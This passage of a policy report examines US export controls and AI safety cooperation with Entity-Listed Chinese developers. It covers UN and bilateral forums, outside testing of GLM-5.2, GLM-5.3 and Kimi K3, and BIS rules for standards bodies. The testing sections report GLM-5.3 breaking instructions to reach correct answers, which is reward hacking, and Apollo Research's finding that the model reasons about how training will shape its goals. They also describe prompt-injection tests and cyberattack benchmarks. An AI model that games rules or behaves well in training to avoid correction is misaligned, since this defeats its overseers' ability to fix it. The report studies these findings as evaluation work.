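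A listed developer could make the same promises on its own, and US export law would not stop it from creating a safety team. Joining would add an audit that American officials and customers might believe. But an American auditor of Zhipu would face much the same licensing problem as an American evaluator. A Chinese or European auditor could avoid most of that problem, though American officials might trust its findings less.

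### Forums that admit states or individuals

No company can join the international network of government AI institutes, whatever its legal status. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and Singapore, launched the network in November 2024 so their testing bodies could work on common methods. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

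China is not a member of the network, although it took part in the summits from which the network grew. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* notes that China attended the 2023 meeting at Bletchley Park despite fierce opposition. China signed the resulting declaration, which called for an "internationally inclusive" research network on frontier AI safety. It has since gained a possible candidate for membership. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) describes the Paris launch, in early 2025, of the China AI Safety & Development Association, which leading Chinese institutions presented as the country's counterpart to the foreign institutes.

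If the members admitted this association, Zhipu and Huawei would gain only indirectly. They might learn which tests foreign governments consider important and how to run them, so that results from Beijing and London would be comparable. The network could offer much of this now by publishing its methods, which would put them outside the EAR. Tests that lose their value once developers have seen them would be harder to share, and members have the most reason to withhold those from a non-member.

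The United Nations is the easiest forum for listed firms to enter, but it offers them the least technical information. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. A researcher from a listed company could in principle serve on it, because the UN does not apply American trade lists. The panel works towards public reports, so most of what its members discuss should qualify as published information or research that they intend to publish.

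Governments lead the Global Dialogue, but companies and other groups can also take part. A listed firm could use it to make its case to countries still writing their AI rules, but would not receive a warning there about a flaw in its model.

In September 2026 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, according to *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) by 俄罗斯卫星通讯社, the Chinese service of the Russian agency Sputnik. When a reporter asked the ministry two months later about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, a spokeswoman, Mao Ning, objected to closed and exclusive groups, as 曾 reported in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026).

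By September 2026, China had also founded its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang had proposed in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. In the same speech, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*, Li called for more global agreement on balancing development with safety and promised support for developing countries.

This is a body for states, so listed firms would take part through the Chinese government or at its invitation. A US listing is unlikely to count against them. The firms could gain influence over shared rules and meet governments that may buy their models. They would gain little information from American or British testers unless those countries joined. Even then, a US member would have to follow US export rules when sharing unpublished technology.

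### The US-China dialogue and the channel for AI incidents

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026. China's commerce ministry said the talks were part of the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). 虎嗅网 reports that they took place during an eight-hour meeting on 20 September at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York. He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer represented the United States.

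The commentary connects the talks with a near-accident that CNN had reported two days earlier. During the war with Iran, an analyst in the US special operations command used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship and got a report that wrongly described it as taking nuclear components to Iran. American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. Neither government has linked this episode to the agreement, so the connection is inferred from the order of the dates.

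Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Washington. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, though US officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. The governments published their statements a day later. The two statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, though Washington calls the subject super intelligence and Beijing calls it AI. Both announced a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with another exchange by or in November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

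The agreement left most practical details unsettled. According to 虎嗅网, the two sides had not agreed on who would decide whether an incident was a serious threat to national security, and China did not want the United States to define the threshold alone. Bessent would lead the American side, but China had not clearly said who would lead its own. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

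Export controls were not part of the bargain. 虎嗅网 reports that Greer had excluded chip controls from the talks. Bessent's department also does not run the Entity List, so he cannot remove the restrictions on Zhipu or Huawei by himself.

#### Whether the November dialogue took place

Before the November meeting, Bessent described a more ambitious agenda. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he said in a speech on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This part of the plan matters most for listed developers, because American testers may not be free to send them that kind of knowledge.

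Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue or any exchange of testing methods. The governments may regard the leaders' conversation as the November round, or officials may have met without publicity. Either way, the public has no agenda, list of participants or conclusions by which to judge the round.

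The leaders' own results were general. Trump told NBC that both sides wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control.

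Bessent gave the most specific account the next day, saying that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how this will work. The promise concerns how armed forces use AI and places no obligations on the companies that develop the models.

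The cooperation was likely to be limited. On 16 November, the same week, the Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips and rented computing. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that at the summit Trump opposed global regulation that might constrain AI. After the September summit, Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, had said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for competing with each other, which makes it very difficult for them to take aggressive action together.

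### Whether governments can pass on what companies may not

In principle, governments can pass on some safety information that companies are not allowed to exchange directly. An American evaluator who found a method for removing the safeguards from a new Zhipu model, but didn't want to publish it, might need a licence to send it to Zhipu.

The evaluator can instead give the method to American officials in the United States, since doing so is not an export. Those officials can decide whether to warn Beijing, and if they do, a Chinese ministry can tell Zhipu to fix the fault. The US government writes the export rules and can authorise its own disclosure, so the law is unlikely to be the main obstacle once Washington wants to warn Beijing.

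The US government has to make the decision to disclose, because a company could not get the same result by writing to the Chinese ministry itself. If the company knew that the ministry would pass the technology to Zhipu, Zhipu would still be the end user and the company would still need a licence.

Officials might well decide not to share the flaw with Zhipu. A working attack on a widely used Chinese model could interest American intelligence agencies, and a method that helps Zhipu repair its model could also help someone in China attack other models. Even willing officials could take weeks to agree on what to send, while people continued to download the faulty weights.

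A short warning would be easier to send than the method. Officials could say that the model gives dangerous help in a certain field, or that criminals are using it against hospitals, without including anything that looks like development technology. Such a warning is also closer to what an incident channel is for. But Zhipu might not be able to reproduce the fault without the method, and many useful findings would be too minor for a channel that the two governments have reserved for serious incidents.

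In September 2026, OpenAI called on governments and operators of critical infrastructure worldwide to set up secure channels for sharing vulnerabilities and threats, according to ABC News. These channels could be used for routine findings as well as emergencies. But a listed developer could benefit only if the US government licensed the technical content in advance or specified which kinds of safety information need no licence, and it is not known to have done either.

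US export law is less of a barrier to information coming from China. Chinese developers have promised transparency to their own government, so Chinese officials may know of test results and incidents that no foreign tester has seen. They could warn the US government about a dangerous model from Zhipu or Huawei without a US licence, but the published text of the September agreement does not specify when they must.

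## Testing Chinese models without their developers' help

Foreign testers can download a model whose weights are public and run it on their own machines, without a government channel or the developer's permission. Doing so sends nothing to the developer. Between July and October 2026, government testers in the United States, Britain and Japan, along with several private organisations, published results for Zhipu's GLM-5.2, its successor GLM-5.3, or both. None of these testers is known to have had help from Zhipu.

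Testers working without the developer's help can establish quite precisely what a finished model can do, but they are much less able to explain how it came to behave that way. They also usually get their results after the public can already download the weights.

### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI, the US centre, completed its assessment of the model on 8 July and published it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). According to the full report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on the centre's own cloud servers. They used the settings that Zhipu recommends and a compressed version of the weights that Zhipu seems to serve to its own customers. To check that they had set the model up correctly, they reproduced two scores that Zhipu had published.

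CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Zhipu had claimed that the model's coding ability was between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker at software engineering than even the older Opus 4.6. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites command-line programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7 per cent.

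The model came closer on public tests. It scored 75.3 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, where Opus 4.8 scored 87.1 per cent, and the two were about level on high-school competition mathematics. Public test questions can end up in training data, which may partly explain why the model came closer on them. CAISI ran the weights itself, so it could use its private test without revealing the questions to Zhipu, as it would have done by using Zhipu's own service.

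Zhipu published no results for GLM-5.2's hacking ability at launch, so CAISI measured it with ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. The test uses 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the official fix, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. The test checks for 16 abilities, up to running any code the attacker chooses. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent of the possible total. Opus 4.8 scored 38.1 per cent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 40.7 per cent, and Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview 57.2 per cent.

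Some of the findings were favorable to Zhipu. Attackers can hijack an AI assistant by hiding instructions in the emails or documents it reads. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks of this kind on GLM-5.2, and none worked. It also used software to tailor attacks to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than other open-weight models did, but fewer than the closed US models. Zhipu had published nothing on this either, so a company deciding whether to let GLM-5.2 handle its email could learn more from the US government's tests than from Zhipu.

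### Measuring the gap in months

Testers often express a model's ability as a lag behind the leading models. To do this, CAISI first places all the models on a single scale. It assumes that each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

This is the simplest form of item response theory, which statisticians developed for human exams. Only the difference between ability and difficulty matters, so CAISI can compare models that have taken somewhat different sets of tests. On its charts, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, so a model with an even chance at some task would solve it about 91 per cent of the time with 400 more points. The lag is the time since a US model with a similar score came out. On hacking, GLM-5.2 scored about the same as Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, so GLM-5.2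 was four months behind.

A single score for ability doesn't show how a model's performance differs between short and long tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in Britain in July 2026, measured the two separately. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The institute then ran GLM-5.2 ten times through "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got only about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older.

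UK AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because there are fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It therefore put the overall gap at four to seven months, down from a range of six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. The institute regards this gap as time for defenders to prepare. If a closed model shows a new hacking ability in April, defenders have until roughly the autumn before anyone can download a model with the same ability.

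The institute also warned that it could not predict from its figures whether open models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 within about a month.

### How much better GLM-5.3 is at hacking

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September 2026, 20 days after Zhipu released the weights. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the agency called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet for cybersecurity tasks and put it about four months behind the leading US systems. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a data note from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates a longer lag. The two organisations combine different tests, and the difference of two or three months between their estimates is probably a fair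 guide to the uncertainty in all such figures.

ExploitBench gives a more direct comparison, because several organisations ran it on both models.

| Tester | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July 2026 | 21.4% | not yet released |
| UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) | 24% | not yet released |
| Zhipu, August 2026 | 24.4% | 54.4% |
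| CAISI, September 2026 | – | about 61% (best of three tries) |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, October 2026, original settings | 17.5% | 3.8% |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, October 2026, corrected settings | 21.0% | 52.1% |

The figures agree well except in one row. Zhipu's own score for GLM-5.3 lies between the two government scores, so on this test the company reported its model's dangerous ability accurately. CAISI's score is higher at least partly because it took the best of three tries, while the Japanese institute generally allowed one.

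#### The Japanese score of 3.8 per cent

Japan's AI safety institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government body. On 2 October it reported, based on a test of GLM-5.2, that advanced ability to write attack code had so far spread to open models only to a limited extent. It then tested GLM-5.3 in the same way. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that the new model's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's.

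GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 points out of 16, well below its predecessor's 2.80. The institute read the logs and found that the model had submitted nothing for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks, so it may have written working attacks that the test didn't count. The institute suspected its own software, which passed information between the model and the test. It changed three settings at once, all concerning the model's reasoning, such as whether the software returned earlier reasoning to the model at the next step. Submissions rose from 19 to 181, and the score to 8.34.

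With the new settings, GLM-5.3 reached the most serious level of attack on eight tasks. Opus 4.8 reached it on one and GLM-5.2 on none. The institute published these results on 30 October and still does not know which of the three settings was responsible.

Zhipu's engineers could perhaps have spotted the problem in one conversation. Without them, a less careful tester might have told the public that one of the most capable hacking models available was nearly harmless. A tester can reduce this risk without the developer's help by first reproducing scores the developer has already published, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. This should reveal this kind of error before the real test begins.

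A successful attack in the test would not necessarily take over anyone's computer, because the institute ran V8 without the other defences of a real browser. But real attackers can give the model better tools and information than the institute did. They can also afford to run it, since the institute estimated that running GLM-5.3 on all 41 tasks would cost about $679.

#### Single attacks and long campaigns

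Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 too, and published its results on 29 September. According to AsiaOne, the model produced working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and sells access to closed models, so it benefits if the public believes open models are dangerous. That is a good reason to want confirmation from other testers, and CAISI and the Japanese institute provide it for hacking ability. Fasano and colleagues also acknowledge the same abilities can help people who defend computer systems.

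The gap looks much wider when a model has to carry out a long attack. Irregular, an AI security company, tests this with scenarios based on real incidents. The model must choose a route into a simulated network, complete steps that depend on one another and recover from mistakes. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was technically comparable to some closed models on bounded tasks but solved none of the scenarios, while GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did better.

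In October, Irregular ran GLM-5.3's official weights through 13 scenarios. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result so far for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine out of ten in a separate, non-identical assessment. The two comparisons are fairly consistent. GLM-5.3 is close to the leaders at writing a single attack but further behind at running a whole operation, the same pattern UK AISI found in GLM-5.2.

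#### Memorised code and broken instructions

Irregular also planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the answer. A model that remembers the original program can find the planted flaw more easily, even without internet access. Irregular had seen closed models do the same.

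This also matters for ExploitBench, because the software flaws it uses are public, as are many of their repairs. The Japanese institute says its results can't show whether GLM-5.3 worked out its attacks or reproduced them from its training data. The scores are therefore poor evidence that the model can find unknown flaws. They are better evidence for comparing models, since the closed ones were probably trained on much of the same material. Even a memorised attack works on a computer whose owner hasn't installed the repair.

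In another set of tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory. Pogorelec reports that the model repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to reach correct answers. Irregular calls this reward hacking, which means getting the result a test rewards by breaking the rules for how to get it. It advised organisations to check how reliably a model follows restrictions before giving it more freedom to act. AsiaOne reports that Reuters had counted at least 20 studies and evaluations documenting deception, hidden failures or attempts to get round restrictions by AI agents running on Chinese models, but found no evidence that any agent had escaped its operator's control.

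#### Reasoning about its own training

In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (15 October 2026), the safety lab Apollo Research reported that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, without prompting, that its actions during training will affect how future models behave. It seemed to be trying to protect goals it believed its developers wanted.

Apollo warned that this reasoning, though it sounds harmless, could preserve bad goals. Developers correct a model by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest. If a model behaves well in training to avoid being changed, the training results look good even though the correction may not have worked. Apollo found this reasoning occasionally, which doesn't show that GLM-5.3 has ever resisted a correction by Zhipu. Outside testers would find that very hard to establish, since any resistance would happen inside Zhipu's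 training runs.

CAISI judged GLM-5.2's safeguards to be mixed because the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but helped with some offensive work. UK AISI, Irregular and Anthropic found that safeguards did little to prevent misuse of the Chinese models they tested.

### Kimi K3, tested before its weights came out

Moonshot, a Beijing company, launched its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the model on 23 July. This was outside testing, or close to it, and it came early enough to influence Moonshot's decision to release the weights, which the company could not later reverse.

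The institutes found that Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading US models. It scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench and failed to run code of the attacker's choice in any of the 41 tasks, whereas the strongest models did so in 20 on average. In "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so the institutes concluded that it could attack a small, weakly defended network on its own once someone had given it a way in.

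The assessment was narrower than usual because, the institutes wrote, the way the model was hosted limited them to a selection of tests. They based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, so it had a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models.

It is not publicly known whether Moonshot cooperated. The assessment mentions no help from the company, and the institutes could have tested the model through a public service, as any customer might. UK AISI had said it intended to test Kimi K3 once the weights were released, which suggests it had no standing arrangement for early access. There is no sign that Moonshot had agreed to wait for the results, or that it would have delayed releasing the weights if the results had been alarming.

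Moonshot is not known to be on the Entity List or the SDN List, so an American tester could probably send it ordinary unpublished findings without a licence, which is often not possible with Zhipu. Yet for both companies, foreign testers publish reports and nobody publicly mentions a private exchange. If Moonshot also gets no more than a public report, listing is probably not the main obstacle to cooperation, although Moonshot is only one example.

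Zhipu's two-week delay in August could have created a similar opportunity, but Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu's tiered access programme gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. A foreign institute would therefore have needed Zhipu's agreement to fully test the model's hacking skills. No government tester is known to have published an assessment before the weights came out.

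### What public weights cannot provide

The most obvious thing these testers lack is time to get faults repaired before release. CAISI published its findings on GLM-5.2 a month after the weights came out. For GLM-5.3, the wait was 20 days for CAISI, 32 for Anthropic and 63 for Japan's institute. By then, anyone could have downloaded a copy, and Zhipu could no longer repair all of them. A tester who finds a serious fault at that stage can warn users and defenders, and hope that the developer fixes its next model.

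Outside testers also have no training records. Zhipu could search GLM-5.3's training data to see whether it included the 41 ExploitBench flaws, a question the Japanese institute had to leave open. It could also check which tasks it was rewarding when the model learned to break instructions like Irregular's, or when it first began to reason about its training. Testers who have only the weights can observe this behaviour repeatedly, but they have to guess at its cause.

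Foreign testers have GLM-5.3 and its starting point, GLM-5.2, but not the internal versions in between. Testing those versions would show whether GLM-5.3's hacking ability grew steadily or appeared suddenly, which would help other developers decide how often to test during training. Foreign testers also can't examine the next model, which may already be in use inside the company.

Reporting flaws to Zhipu is also difficult. A confidential technical report may need a US export licence, and a published one has to leave out the details that would most help an attacker, which are often the ones Zhipu would need to fix the flaws. CAISI published its report on GLM-5.2 four weeks before Zhipu announced GLM-5.3. Zhipu could have used the report, but nothing public shows that it did. When Irregular's results came out in October, Zhipu did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according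 to AsiaOne.

Having no relationship with the developer does have advantages. Zhipu couldn't delay or soften any of these reports, and it couldn't supply a specially prepared version of the model, because the testers had the same weights as everyone else. Anyone who doubts the results can repeat the tests. When testers don't trust a company's government, this independence may be worth more than a guided look at an unreleased model.

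### The access that American developers give

US developers give the two governments' testers much more access. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, that provided for access to major new models before and after release. Testers in direct contact with a developer can also get flaws fixed. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day.

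The assessment of GLM-5.2 shows another difference. When CAISI measured the hacking and other abilities of Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, it used versions with their system-level safeguards switched off. These safeguards are protections around a model, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and they are on in the public versions. Switching them off shows more accurately what the model could do if someone misused it.

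A downloaded GLM model has no such outer protections, so CAISI didn't need Zhipu to switch anything off. In this respect, having public weights is nearly as good for a tester as having the developer's help. Public weights also allow more than the access CAISI had to the OpenAI and Anthropic models, which it reached through cloud services without running their weights on its own servers. UK AISI points out that some safety research requires the weights, including some of the work of its model transparency team. A researcher who wants to study the inside of a capable model may therefore find it easier to work with one from a blacklisted company than with one from OpenAI or Anthropic.

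No listed developer is known to have given a foreign evaluator access to early model versions, records or staff. Zhipu can arrange at least some of this access, because its security partners had GLM-5.3 before it released the weights. But all the red-teaming partners that ChinaTechNews names are Chinese.

US law would not have stopped Zhipu from inviting others to test its models. Zhipu could offer Japan's institute early access to its next model without US approval, and the institute could send back a private report if the report contained no American technology. Neither Zhipu nor the institute is known to have suggested this.

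### China's Announcement No. 48

Testing from public weights works only as long as Chinese developers publish weights that foreigners can download. China's Announcement No. 48, of October 2026, could limit that access. It contains draft restrictions on exporting the weights of frontier models and a registration duty that is already in force.

The draft sets its size threshold at 2 trillion parameters, the trained numbers that make up a model's weights. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026), so the size threshold would not have kept it in China. Kimi K3 would reach the threshold only if it were about twice as large as Kimi K2, Moonshot's 2025 model, which had roughly 1 trillion.

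The two GLM models show the weakness of a limit based on size. They have the same number of parameters, yet the newer model scored two and a half times as high at writing attacks in the Japanese tests. All of that increase came from further training. A developer could therefore make a model far more dangerous without bringing it any closer to 2 trillion parameters. A large but mediocre model, meanwhile, would need permission to be exported. An advantage of using size is that anyone with the weights can count the parameters, so officials don't have to argue with a company about how a test was set up. The Japanese institute's first result shows how badly a limit based on test scores could go wrong.

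The restrictions could have a large effect on the models they do cover. Foreigners can download weights as soon as a developer posts them publicly, so a developer would presumably need approval before the usual kind of open release. It could still sell access to the model as a service, if Beijing allowed it. Foreign testers would then be in the position that UK AISI and CAISI were in with Kimi K3 before its weights came out. They would have fewer tests to choose from and could no longer study the model's internals, they would have to show the developer any private questions they used, and they could not be sure that the model stayed the same from week to week.

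If China restricted a model's export, fewer people could misuse it and foreigners would be safer from it, but they would also know less about it. The restriction would address UK AISI's main worry about open releases, which is that nobody can undo them, more directly than anything Western governments have done.

The restrictions would also change cooperation with a listed developer. If China adopted the draft and Zhipu's next flagship exceeded the threshold, Zhipu might need Beijing's approval to lend the weights to an American tester, who might need Washington's approval to send back confidential findings. Either government could stop the exchange. But the restrictions might give both sides a reason to arrange one, because foreign testers could no longer download the weights publicly.

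Comments on the draft closed on 15 November. The Chinese government did not appear to have published a final version by early December, so for now only the registration duty applies.

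## Huawei and the export rules for standards bodies

Unlike testing a model that can be downloaded, writing an international standard requires the participants to talk to one another, and much of that discussion happens before anything is public. When the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, American engineers were already serving with Huawei's on many committees. The Commerce Department took five years and several attempts to settle what the Americans were allowed to tell them.

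### The 5G permission of May 2019

BIS added Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates to the Entity List on 16 May 2019. Exporters then needed a licence to send them even ordinary unpublished technology that most other Chinese companies could receive without one.

Four days later, BIS's *Temporary General License* (2019) relaxed this for 90 days, allowing companies to deal with Huawei on the pre-listing terms for a few purposes. One was developing 5G mobile standards in a "duly recognized international standards body". BIS gave eight examples, including the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and 3GPP, the partnership that writes the 5G specifications. Before releasing anything, a company had to certify in writing that the release met the conditions, and keep the certification on file.

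When BIS named 5G, it created doubt about every other standard. Hill (2019), in *Standards bodies ask for clarity on Huawei interactions*, reported that more than two dozen American groups, including the Ethernet Alliance and the HDMI Forum, had asked the department for a clear exemption because they couldn't tell whether their work was open enough to count as public. Some had suspended Huawei or kept it out of technical discussions, and IEEE, the engineering association, briefly restricted Huawei staff's work as reviewers.

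The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which represents the United States in ISO, argued that work in ISO committees had never needed permission. It reasoned that information shared there is public at every stage because nobody has to keep it confidential. But ANSI relied on guidance the Treasury had given it in 2012 and 2015 about a different set of restrictions, and BIS had not confirmed ANSI's view.

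### August 2019: the permission disappears

On 19 August 2019 BIS extended the temporary licence but removed the clause on 5G standards. The revised *Temporary General License* (2019) states that existing rules were enough, since published information is outside the EAR and anything else needs a licence.

BIS's *General Advisory Opinion Concerning Prohibited Activities in the Standards Setting or Development* (2019), posted at the same time, showed how little companies could still do without a licence. If unpublished technology subject to the EAR was involved, a company needed a licence to take part in a closed working group with Huawei "or another listed entity", to upload a document to a members-only website, or to give a presentation in a private meeting. It could circulate a draft without one only if it intended the contents to become public. Standards committees do most of their work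 in these ways. An engineer could still attend, but had to judge before each remark whether it contained controlled technology.

*U.S. Commerce Department Clarifies Rules for Dealing with Huawei in Standards Setting* (2020), an alert from the law firm Wiley, identified the main remaining doubt as whether the ban covers the preparatory material that committees routinely exchange but nobody intends to publish.

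Ari Schwartz, a former White House cybersecurity official, found in *Standards Bodies Are Under Friendly Fire in the War on Huawei* (2020) that some standards organisations responded by expelling Huawei and some by opening all their meetings to the public. Others kept Huawei as a member and barred American companies from any work that directly involved it. He thought many had done this, which left the Americans silent while Huawei took part.

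### June 2020: an exemption for Huawei alone

BIS withdrew the advisory opinion ten months later. BIS's *Release of "Technology" to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020) let companies release some technology without a licence to Huawei and the 114 affiliates BIS had listed by then. The technology had to be EAR99 (on no specific control list) or controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, a light control just above EAR99. The company also had to release it to members of a "standards organization" to help develop or revise a standard.

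The Commerce Department said in *Commerce Clears Way for U.S. Companies to More Fully Engage* (2020) that this change restored the rules that applied before Huawei was listed, but only for standards work, not for commercial disclosures. It named artificial intelligence as one of the fields that standards would shape.

BIS received 22 relevant comments on the rule. All broadly supported it, but most said companies were still uncertain, chiefly because the exemption covered no listed firm except Huawei. This mattered particularly for AI because BIS had listed several Chinese AI and surveillance companies in October 2019, including SenseTime, iFlytek and the camera maker Dahua. An American engineer could now explain a proposal to a colleague from Huawei without a licence, but might need one if someone from iFlytek was also present.

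BIS had also taken its definition of a standards organisation from a circular issued by the White House budget office. The definition suited traditional bodies with formal procedures better than it suited the industry consortia that write many computing standards.

### September 2022: all listed firms, with gaps

BIS's *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* (2022) extended the exemption to other listed firms and to software and some encryption technology. BIS also replaced its definition of a qualifying organisation with a definition of "standards-related activity", so consortia no longer had to imitate the procedures of a traditional standards body.

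A company could release the permitted technology or software to a listed firm without a licence if it did so for a standards-related activity and the resulting standard was meant to be published. It still needed a licence if nobody intended to publish the standard, or for a private conversation with a listed firm's employee that had nothing to do with the standard.

Gesmer Updegrove (2022), a law firm that advises standards organisations, told clients that the rule gave them almost everything they had asked for. It still wanted to know what BIS meant by "low-level technology", and whether a standard counts as published if only an organisation's members can get it.

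A more serious problem was that BIS had lifted only one of the licence requirements a participant might trigger. It had described the exemption as applying to the whole Entity List, but it did not work for firms whose entries relied on certain other provisions. BIS later acknowledged that it had added more than 400 such entries since June 2020. The exemption also did not cover parties that BIS restricts without listing, such as some military users. Companies therefore had to keep checking every participant. One organisation told BIS that its lawyers would probably forbid it to attend any meeting where listed firms might be present.

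### July 2024: outside the export rules altogether

BIS's *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations* (2024) removed qualifying technology and software from the scope of the EAR when a company releases them for a standards-related activity. Since the change took effect on 18 July 2024, the company no longer has to check who else is taking part for EAR purposes. Under the earlier rules, the technology remained subject to the EAR, and BIS waived the licence requirement for certain recipients.

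The regulation defines a standard as any document that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics "for common and repeated use", covering products or the processes and methods used to make them. A standards-related activity is the development, adoption or application of a standard. This includes revising, interpreting and implementing a standard, as well as conformity assessment, which means checking whether something meets it.

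A release must satisfy two conditions:

- The technology or software is EAR99, controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, or in one of a few named categories, mainly concerning encryption.
- The standard is already published, or the activity takes place with the intention of publishing it.

BIS also addressed several outstanding complaints. The exemption now clearly covers work on a standard after its publication and standards that a government makes compulsory. A standard available only to members counts as published if any interested person can pay the fee and join.

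Scheetz, Shane and colleagues (2024) point out in *Commerce Department Removes Key Export Control Barriers for U.S. Industry Participants* that the exemption does not apply to more sensitive technology or to technical data under the separate rules for military exports. BIS refused to exempt everything that happens inside a recognised standards body, so members can't use a committee as cover for other business. In *The EAR and "Standards-Related Activities"*, the Linux Foundation suggests recording the intention to publish, for instance in meeting minutes. The exemption also does not affect the Treasury's sanctions on Sber.

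#### Whether the rule is final

BIS issued the 2024 rule as an "interim final rule", which took effect immediately while the bureau collected comments. BIS appears not to have issued a final version. A week later, BIS (2024) published a correction, but only to restore some unrelated Entity List wording that it had changed by mistake. In October 2024, it added some space technology to the permitted categories (Thompson Hine, *BIS, DDTC Publish a Series of Rules to Modernize U.S. Space-Related Export*, 2024). The regulation in force on 17 August 2026 contains the 2024 text with that one amendment.

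Companies can rely on an interim final rule as they would on a final one. But BIS does not have to consult the public before changing export rules, so it could narrow the exemption as abruptly as it withdrew the 5G permission in 2019.

### The government's reasoning

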